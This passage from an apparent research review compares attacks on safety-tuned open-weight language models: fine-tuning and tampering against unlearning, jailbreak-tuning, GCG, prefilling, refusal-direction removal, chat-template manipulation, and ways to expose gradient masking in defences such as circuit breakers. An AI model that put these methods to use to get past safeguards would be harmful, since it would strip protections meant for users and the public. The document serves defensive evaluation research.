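$W_0$ and $W$ are accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U$ are general utility before and after. A score of 1 means the model can only guess on hazardous biology questions but has lost no general utility. Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking defence, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility by only 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy almost as far, to 0.28, but it cut utility by 0.38, so its score was only 0.09.

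These are the results for the best version from five of the methods:

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
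| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Across all eight methods, the best text attack recovered at most 14 points, while tampering recovered at least 31 points on every method except TAR. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks.

Co-authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute then ran a proprietary text attack that the rest of the team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This is probably the more useful figure, because evaluators mostly worry about attacks they haven't seen yet.

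A single fine-tuning update on 64 texts about harmless biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on biology papers could in principle teach a model the answers, but one update is very unlikely to teach that much, so the unlearning had probably hidden most of the knowledge without deleting it.

The text attacks were at a disadvantage, though, because Che and colleagues required every attack to be universal. PAIR normally rewrites each request separately, so they changed it to look for one suffix that would work on every question, which probably made it weaker. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning beats reusable attack text, but weaker evidence that it beats text tailored to each question.

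Fine-tuning also took little compute. The researchers list 1–16 forward and backward passes for each fine-tuning attack, 600 of each for the embedding attack, and 5,120–25,600 forward passes for GCG. However, their detailed settings show that four of the nine fine-tuning runs on unlearned models used 25 or 50 updates. Even so, fine-tuning took far fewer passes than the embedding attack or GCG, although a pass over a large batch of long texts takes more compute than a pass over one short prompt.

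### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Che and colleagues also checked whether different attacks tended to succeed on the same models. They measured how much accuracy each model gained under each of eleven attacks, then used principal component analysis to see whether fewer numbers per model could summarize those eleven gains. For example, if attack A raises three models' accuracy by 2, 3 and 5 points, and attack B raises it by 4, 6 and 10, then B's gains are always double A's, and one number per model can replace two. Three numbers per model captured 89% of the variation in all eleven.

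The researchers take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. But the 89% may depend heavily on the data. They centred each attack's results without rescaling them, so an attack that moves accuracy by 40 points counts for much more than one that moves it by 3. Fine-tuning therefore probably produced most of the variation to be explained. Also, 64 of the models are snapshots from only eight training methods, so many are similar.

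The text attacks mostly worked on the same models, with pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with text attacks and with each other. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers were less correlated with each other than the text attacks were with inner-layer vectors.

Four tampering attacks did best on roughly the same models as the text attacks: vectors at the input, vectors at an inner layer, pruning, and benign fine-tuning. An evaluator could therefore use them to help predict which models are most vulnerable to text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for this prediction, but it nearly always recovered more than the text attacks did, so it gives a cautious estimate of how much an unknown text attack might recover.

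Only the results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still clearly correlated with those of the institute's proprietary attack. When the researchers predicted the strongest text attack's result from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, but it didn't consistently improve predictions for the average text attack. Success on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted how the models would do on the institute's own biology test.

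They repeated the experiment with refusals, using nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on all eight refusing models. Three components captured 96% of the variation, but this means little with only nine models.

One text attack, Cascade, did perform as well as fine-tuning. It is a proprietary multi-turn method from Haize Labs, and the single-turn tampering attacks generally didn't beat it. Fine-tuning results are therefore not a reliable upper bound on how well text attacks can work.

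### Tuned attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because papers on tamper resistance used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their defences. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including base models and five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their nine attacks were six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of benign fine-tuning, and an embedding-space attack. They didn't include GCG or any other search for adversarial prompts, so the benchmark can't be used to rank prompt attacks against tampering attacks.

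For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations, using earlier results to choose what to try next. The configurations varied in settings such as the learning rate, the number of updates and the format of the conversations. The researchers discarded every configuration that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, for example, so an attacked version had to score at least 53%. The researchers then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining configurations.

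MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

The procedure has two weaknesses. The search maximised only the StrongREJECT score, and the researchers applied the utility limit afterwards. A search that considered utility from the start might have found stronger attacks within that limit. The researchers also measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, which gives a score near 59% a standard error of about two points. With the limit six points below the starting score, some configurations could have passed or failed by chance.

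The average scores across the 21 models were:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

The gaps between the highest-scoring attacks are too small to mean much on their own, particularly since each score is the best of up to 40. But the leading version of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, so its advantage is fairly consistent. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Benign fine-tuning did less damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

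The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7–8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues didn't tune it because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. They instead used fixed settings that had worked well in an earlier paper by Schwinn and Geisler.

The researchers also tested larger models, with 30 configurations per attack. LoRA scored 0.86 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.81 on Qwen3-8B, and it had a similar advantage on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. Jailbreak-tuning scored 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B. The embedding attack wasn't run on the larger models, so we can't tell from these tests whether it is also weak there.

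### Other comparisons

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* compares attacks on a model's input text, input vectors and inner workings, but does not include fine-tuning. An attack succeeded on a request if any of 20 replies was unsafe. The text attack was I-GCG. The attacks on inner workings blended the activations of harmful and harmless requests, switched off neurons linked to refusal, or removed a refusal direction.

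| Model | No attack | I-GCG | Soft prompt | Blended activations | Neurons off | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 9% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 59% | 96% | 94% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 49% | 92% | 96% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 68% | 93% | 93% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 96% | 85% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 89% |

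SmolLM3 and Mistral complied with nearly everything before any attack, so they can't be used to measure how well an attack breaks refusals. On the other four models, the averages were 66% for I-GCG, 79% for soft prompts, 46% for blended activations, 92% for switching off neurons and 94% for removing a direction. Changing activations was therefore not always more effective than changing the input.

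Soft prompts lowered Mistral's rate of unsafe replies from 99% to 70%. The model already answered almost every request without them, so they must have spoiled some of its answers.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also found that removing refusal directions worked better than text attacks. Removing two to seven directions beat GCG and a second text attack on almost all of the eight models tested, even though the text attacks could adapt to each request and the directions stayed fixed. On the hardest target, a Mistral model with circuit breaking, removing directions had a 26% success rate and the other attacks essentially failed. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its results use the best number of directions for each model.

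*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared removing a direction with fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. Removal succeeded on 99% of requests and fine-tuning on 76.6%. Against the TAR defence, the rates were 83% and 50.4%. But in the paper's main experiments, removal counted as successful if any of up to 96 settings worked on a request, which is much more generous than testing one fine-tuned model. Removal also succeeded there on only 26% of the same benchmark's requests against TAR, below the 50.4% for fine-tuning, so which attack does better against a defended model can depend on the set-up.

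*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* compares its own attack, which optimizes the embedding vectors of the request, with GCG, BEAST and an earlier soft-prompt method on four models. The new attack had nearly the same success rate on all four models. The success rates of the other three attacks varied widely between models, so a comparison on only one model could rank those three in almost any order.

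The models in these experiments were all much smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026. *Fool's Gold* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 at 753 billion, about 40 and 11 times the size of the largest model in TamperBench. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The fine-tuning results up to 70 billion parameters give no reason to expect that size alone protects these larger models, but the attacks could rank differently on them.

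### Why the rankings disagree

Schwinn and colleagues found input vectors slightly better than fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues found them clearly worse. Their experiments differed in at least six ways:

| | Schwinn and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | No refusal phrase in the reply | Graded score for compliance and quality |
| Fine-tuning | One recipe, 100 examples | Best of 40 configurations, 1,350 examples |
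| Input vectors | Compared several optimisers and numbers of vectors | Fixed settings from an earlier paper |
| Utility | No limit | At most a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro |
| Models | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 models, mostly newer |
| Reuse of vectors | One set for all requests | Probably a new set for each request |

The utility cap does not explain fine-tuning's lead, which would have been at least as large without it. The cap excludes the most harmful fine-tuned models, so it can only lower fine-tuning's scores. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the cap, those scores rose.

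Unequal tuning is a much better candidate, because each team put more effort into the attack that won. Partial evidence suggests that this effort matters. In Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, changing only the stopping point could turn the vectors' lead into a tie or a clear loss. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, training LoRA on 3,000 examples instead of 64 raised its best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. But neither team compared a tuned embedding attack with tuned fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

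The choice of judge could matter because vectors sometimes produce a compliant opening followed by a poor answer. A search for refusal phrases would miss the poor answer, but StrongREJECT would give it a lower score. The spoiled answers from Mistral fit this explanation. But Schwinn and colleagues also used a toxicity classifier, which rated replies from the embedding attack as significantly more toxic than those from the fine-tuned model. Their result therefore doesn't depend only on phrase matching, although a toxic reply isn't necessarily a useful one.

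Hossain and colleagues tried a second judge, which lowered the average malicious score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.76 and left their main findings largely unchanged. But both judges used the StrongREJECT scale. Scoring both teams' replies with both kinds of judge would test the explanation directly, without running new attacks.

The model clearly affects how well input vectors work, but its age is a poor explanation for the differences. The 58% for soft prompts on Llama-3.1-8B would fit the idea that newer models resist input vectors better than Llama-2 does, but the 95% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is also newer than Llama-2, would not.

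Reusing the vectors may have helped Schwinn and colleagues. With twenty vectors on Llama-2, a single set shared across requests succeeded on 95.6% of the requests it was trained on, measured at the last step. Training a separate set for each of those requests succeeded on 68.5% when the researchers stopped at the first affirmative reply. Fitting one set to many requests may prevent the optimiser from exploiting quirks of a single request at the expense of the answer. When a reply from any point in the run could count as a success, the rates were almost the same (98.3% and 100%). Reuse would therefore matter mainly if TamperBench scored a single reply per request.

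It would also help explain why the teams disagree about how much compute the attacks need, since an attacker has to train universal vectors only once. The embedding attack in TamperBench used a lot of compute, which suggests that it worked on each request separately.

Che and colleagues' results favour fine-tuning but don't settle the dispute. Che's team limited the norm of their vectors, which Schwinn and colleagues deliberately did not do, and most of the Che team's experiments measured recovered biology knowledge instead of refusals. Unequal tuning has the most direct support of the possible explanations, and it would be enough to reverse a lead as small as the one on Llama-2. It is less clear that tuning alone could close the larger gap in TamperBench.

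## Why an attack succeeds on one safety-tuned model and fails on another

An attack that succeeds on most requests against one model can fail on almost all of them against another. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues ran GCG against ten open-weight chat models in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), and its success rate ranged from 1% on Llama-3.2-1B to 70% on Vicuna-13B.

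Differences between the tests account for some of this spread. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, got 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B with a much smaller search. They used different requests and a different judge, and Boreiko and colleagues put the safety instructions from Llama-2's system prompt in front of every conversation.

An attack's success also depends on its objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compares two objectives for GCG on five models. With the usual token-forcing loss, which targets one fixed opening to the response, success ranged from 32% on Llama-2-7B to 86% on Vicuna-7B. With a judge's score as the reward, it ranged from 56% to 95%. Vicuna gained only 9 points from the change, but Llama-3-8B gained 38. Much of Llama-3's apparent resistance was therefore resistance to producing that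 fixed opening. The optimiser can also change which model looks safer. With the token-forcing loss, GCG did about equally well on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B (32% and 35%), while projected gradient descent reached 17% on the first and 57% on the second.

These choices don't explain everything, though. Vicuna was easier to attack than Llama-2 in every one of these comparisons.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

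*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

These openings have a large effect even on the base versions of both models, which have no safety tuning. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model usually continues one that has already begun. A model could therefore pass most safety tests if tuning made refusal openings more likely and changed little else.

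To check whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared each tuned model with its base version at every position of a harmful answer. Their measure was the KL divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_v p_k(v) \log \frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)},$$

where $p_k(v)$ and $q_k(v)$ are the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to token $v$ at position $k$, after the same request and the same earlier tokens.

In a simplified version of the model that refuses cooking questions, only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first position, the tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, so the divergence is 2.16. After "Sure" and a comma, the tuned model gives "here" a probability of 0.80 and the base model gives it 0.85, so the divergence is only 0.009. In the real models, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens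 than later on.

This would explain why it helps an attacker to force an opening. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Tuning can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. An attacker who raises that factor again gets the rest of the answer at nearly its original probability.

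Prefilling is the simplest way to do this. The attacker writes the first tokens of the reply and lets the model continue. Five tokens of a harmful answer raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from almost zero to 42.1%, and forty tokens raised it to 57.0%. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the account predicts. But the model still failed to give a harmful answer 43% of the time after forty tokens of one, so its tuning may reach somewhat further than the opening. (Some of those failures may have nothing to do with safety, since even the base model gave harmful replies to only 68.6% of requests.)

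Fine-tuning attacks also fit this account. Six updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the next-token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens during the same kind of training, the success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this penalty, but an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

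The most direct test was to make the safety tuning deeper by training Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which the reply starts with harmful text, often for dozens of tokens, and then turns into a refusal.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
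| GCG, the researchers' own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the researchers' own requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training examples look almost exactly like prefilling attacks, so the results in the first two rows are the least surprising. GCG is a fairer test, and it was still half as successful on the researchers' own requests. The deeper model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Still, the results are good evidence that shallow tuning helps several different attacks succeed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for another training method, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 and improved resistance to prefilling.

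The opening of a reply doesn't determine the rest. In one example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG raised Gemma-1.1-7B's probability of producing the target opening to more than 60%, but the rest of the reply was harmless. In other cases, models refused in their first sentences but then answered the request.

The early-token account is also better at explaining why attacks work at all than why they work on some models and not others. Qi and colleagues measured two model families and found that safety tuning was shallow in both. If depth explained the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2, Vicuna's tuning should be shallower than Llama-2's, but they didn't test this.

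### The refusal direction

A second explanation concerns activations rather than output tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the direction along which the averages differ. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction, so they kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts.

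Removing this direction disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even a harmless question about the benefits of yoga, so the direction helps cause refusals. Removing it left general ability nearly intact. In the largest model of each family, the change in MMLU accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +0.1 points, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and conspiracies, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

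The finding may also explain how adversarial suffixes work. On Qwen-1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contribute most to this activation normally draw on the words of the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mainly on the suffix. A suffix might therefore fail on models where these parts still draw more on the request, though the analysis covered only one suffix on one small model.

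If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, an attacker could search directly for text that suppresses it. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) replaced GCG's usual loss with the strength of that direction. On Llama-2-7B, the best version of this attack produced replies without refusal phrases 91% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG and 98% for removing the direction outright.

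The attack was less successful than those numbers suggest. Without any attack, 39% of replies already lacked the listed phrases. Two stricter judges rated at most 9% of the replies to the new suffixes as harmful, compared with 54% and 62% when the researchers removed the direction itself. The suffixes mostly changed how the model declined. Each search had only 200 steps, so a longer one might do better. Still, the result suggests that a direction can be hard to change through the prompt even when it is easy to edit inside the model.

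Refusal probably involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. They found several that work independently, and cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

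Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the request and another for refusal just after it. A jailbreak could then suppress refusal without hiding the request's harmfulness, which matches the earlier finding that fine-tuned models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Models could also differ in several ways, so an attack that suppresses one component might be enough on one model but leave refusal working on another.

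### System prompts and chat templates

Some differences between models disappear when the system prompt does. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models and tested each with and without its default system prompt:

| Model | Success with system prompt | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
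| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2 looks far more robust than Qwen when both models use their system prompts, but without them the 7B Llama-2 is slightly easier to break than the Qwen model of the same size. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions.

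The second column is usually the relevant one for white-box attacks, because the attacker can delete the system prompt. Ranking models by the first column could therefore be badly misleading.

The markers in the chat template also matter. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm is strongest at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When these tokens were inserted partway through a reply, the signal at them separated harmful from harmless text much better than the signal at the reply's own tokens, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions in the same part of the template, between the request and the reply. An attacker may therefore weaken refusals without optimising anything, by altering or omitting these markers. The size of the effect could depend on how consistently the developer used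 the template in safety training.

### Whether larger models are safer

Several studies report that GCG works less well on larger models. Tan and colleagues got attack success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4o as the judge. They suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which are harder to search, but they didn't measure this. The three models also come from different developers, and gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search used less than a tenth as many candidates as the original GCG experiments.

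Cakar and colleagues tested Soft-GCG, their faster version of GCG that optimises mixtures of tokens, on models from a single family, Gemma 3. The attack's success rate fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. It was 100% on the 270-million-parameter model, but that model had become incoherent. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but all sizes share it, so it can't explain the trend by itself.

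Plain GCG scored 80.6% on Gemma-3-4B in Li and colleagues' tests, while Soft-GCG scored 33.6% in a separate study. The two studies scored replies differently, so the gap is only approximate, but it is large enough to suggest that Soft-GCG probably failed on many requests where a better search could have succeeded. The same problem might explain Soft-GCG's 0% on the 12-billion-parameter model.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, address the question more directly by counting FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. These are the averages per request needed to break half of the requests on two Qwen2.5 models, in trillions:

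| Attack | 0.5B model | 7B model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Part of GCG's increase in cost comes from running a bigger model. Given the average text lengths in the paper, one GCG step costs roughly five times as much on the larger model, so the number of steps must have risen about fourfold. The paper's cost formula also includes a judge, which costs the same whatever the target and accounts for most of the cost of a template attempt. A template attempt therefore costs nearly the same on both models, so the number of attempts rose about two and a half times. Measured in steps or attempts rather than cost, the larger model's advantage against GCG is not much greater than its advantage against templates.

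Ehghaghi and colleagues also gave GCG at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the original experiments. Within that limit, its success rate fell from 99% to 73% between the two sizes, while PAIR and the templates stayed at 94% or more. Longer searches don't show a clear effect of model size. In HarmBench results that Arditi and colleagues reproduce, GCG succeeded on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of requests to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. In the ten-model comparison, the smallest model had the lowest rate.

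The evidence mostly suggests that larger models take more compute to search, and this helps only against some attacks. Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning in tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters, and removing the refusal direction worked about equally well on all three sizes of Qwen.

Later training can matter more than size. Tulu 3 is a family of 8-billion-parameter models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after training on preferred answers, and 54% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The templates succeeded on 50%, 67% and 90% at the same stages. The final model, which most people would use, was the easiest to attack.

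### Models trained to resist attack

Some developers train their models specifically to withstand attacks. This usually works best against whatever the training resembled:

| Model or method | Trained against | Early result | What later or different attacks achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG suffixes | GCG 7.8% | PAIR 59.9%, TAP-T 68.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Adversarial prompts in ordinary language | PAIR down from 98% to 75% | GCG up from 36% to 67% |
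| Circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B | Harmful replies, whatever causes them | GCG 2.5%, input vectors 9.6% | GCG with a judge's reward 23%, input vectors 100% |
| TAR | Simulated fine-tuning | Two attacks left biology accuracy at 25%, the guessing level | Best of five runs above 60% |

Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 by running GCG during training and teaching the model to refuse the resulting prompts. GCG's suffixes are gibberish, and the resistance barely carried over to PAIR and TAP-T, which use readable prompts. SafeRL resists readable prompts better than it resists GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute its weakness against GCG to training that covered only natural language, although this wouldn't by itself explain why the model became weaker than it was before that training. SafeRL's protection also varied by topic, with template attacks needing about five times as much computation to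 break half of the harassment requests as half of the cybercrime requests.

Running GCG for every training example is slow. Continuous adversarial training, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) applied to chat models, changes the input vectors instead. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(e + \delta;\, \theta)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta).$$

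The inner step looks for the small change $\delta$ to the input vectors $e$ that most weakens the refusal, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model still refuses. The last term keeps ordinary answers useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the inner step is fast because it can follow the gradient instead of searching over tokens. But the training covers only changes up to size $\varepsilon$, and an attacker with the weights can make larger changes or retrain the model.

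Latent adversarial training makes similar changes to activations inside the network. Che and colleagues broke eight unlearning methods by tampering, including one that used latent adversarial training. That experiment tested suppressed knowledge, so it doesn't measure how well latent adversarial training protects refusals.

Circuit breakers take a different approach. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that every successful attack has to end in a harmful reply, so they targeted the activations that produce one. For harmful text, they trained the new model's activations $h'$ to be at right angles to the original activations $h$, by minimising

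$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right).$$

For instance, if the original activations were (2, 1), new activations of (−1, 2) would bring this loss to zero. A second loss kept activations on harmless text close to their original values. On Llama-3-8B, the defence cut GCG's success from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while barely reducing general ability. Most surprisingly, it reportedly also cut the success of an unlimited attack on the input vectors from 80.4% to 9.6%.

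Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, tested that claim with three changes to the attack and no tuning:

| Attack on the input vectors | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and a new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

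The new starting text stopped the models from repeating the letter "x", which had filled the original text. The first two changes require no extra computation. The third favors the attack more, because it gives it twenty chances at each request. Schwinn and Geisler checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found one false success among the random replies they read and three missed successes among twenty replies judged harmless, so a lenient judge probably didn't cause the result.

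*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also made GCG more effective against circuit breakers by replacing its objective. Success on Llama-3 with this defence rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search used harmful answers from the undefended model as targets, though this covered only requests that had already worked on that model. Many of the replies began to stutter towards the end. The same objective reached 73% on ordinary Llama-3, so the defence still helped, but less than its developers had estimated.

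The defended models in TamperBench did no better, since at least one attack broke each of them.

### Gradient masking

A defence can stop an attack by making its gradient uninformative without fixing the model's weakness. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model then looks robust to anyone who relies on that gradient, but an attacker who finds another way to exploit the weakness will still succeed.

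Suppose a defence in the invented model with two-number embeddings rounds every number in the input to the nearest whole number. The word "now" lies at (0, 0), and a tiny step in any direction rounds back to (0, 0). The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never moves. But swapping in "kindly", which lies at (1, 0), still cuts the loss from 1.5 to 0.75.

One test for gradient masking is to use a stronger optimiser. Masking in real models is often partial, with gradients that are tiny or erratic rather than exactly zero. If a defence shrinks the gradient a thousandfold, an ordinary gradient step becomes a thousand times shorter, but a signed step stays the same length because it uses only the sign of each gradient component. This could be one reason signed steps helped against circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack very sensitive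 to its step size, and a poorly chosen step size could also explain the improvement. The distinction matters when designing a defence, but either way the original success rate was too low.

An attack without gradients is a second check. In the toy model, it would find "kindly" by trying it. On Llama-3.2-1B, Boreiko and colleagues got a 95% success rate with random search, compared with 1% for GCG. The random-search attack also wraps the request in a fixed template, which may explain much of its success, but the model was clearly less robust than GCG's result suggested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports a cleaner comparison on Llama-3-8B, where random swaps beat ordinary GCG when the judge-based objective picked the best candidate. Neither model had a special defence, so GCG can fail for reasons other than a useless gradient.

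An attacker can also build the attack on an undefended copy of the model and transfer it. In the toy model without rounding, the gradient leads to (2, 0), and this input works just as well once the defence is switched on. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a similar result for transfer between different models. Llama-2 had resisted direct attacks, but attacks built on Vicuna-7B succeeded almost every time on Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. Prompts that break Llama-2 evidently existed, and the direct search had missed them. A failed transfer is less informative, since the defence may have changed the model enough that breaking it takes different prompts.

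The last test is an embedding attack with no limit on the vectors. If it does worse than a text attack of the same length, the optimisation has gone wrong. Zou and colleagues' original results already showed an embedding attack doing worse than text attacks. On Mistral with circuit breakers, the embedding attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests, PAIR on 23.3% and TAP-T on 17.5%. On R2D2, the embedding attack succeeded on 46.3% and TAP-T on 68.7%. The prompts may have differed in length, so the comparison isn't strict, but it needs no new experiments and would have been a good reason to distrust the low figures.

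The same tests could help settle the question about size. The 0% on Gemma-3-12B comes from a single gradient-based method with a small budget, and Cakar and colleagues report no gradient-free, transfer or embedding attack on that model.

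## Matching what each attacker may change and spend

Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly agree on how much an attack may change an image. The attacker can alter each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, say 3% of its range, so the picture looks the same to a person and its correct label doesn't change. Of two attacks under the same limit, the stronger is the one that fools the classifier more often. Boreiko and colleagues credit this agreement with significant progress in making image classifiers robust, although they think it also held back work on other kinds of limit.

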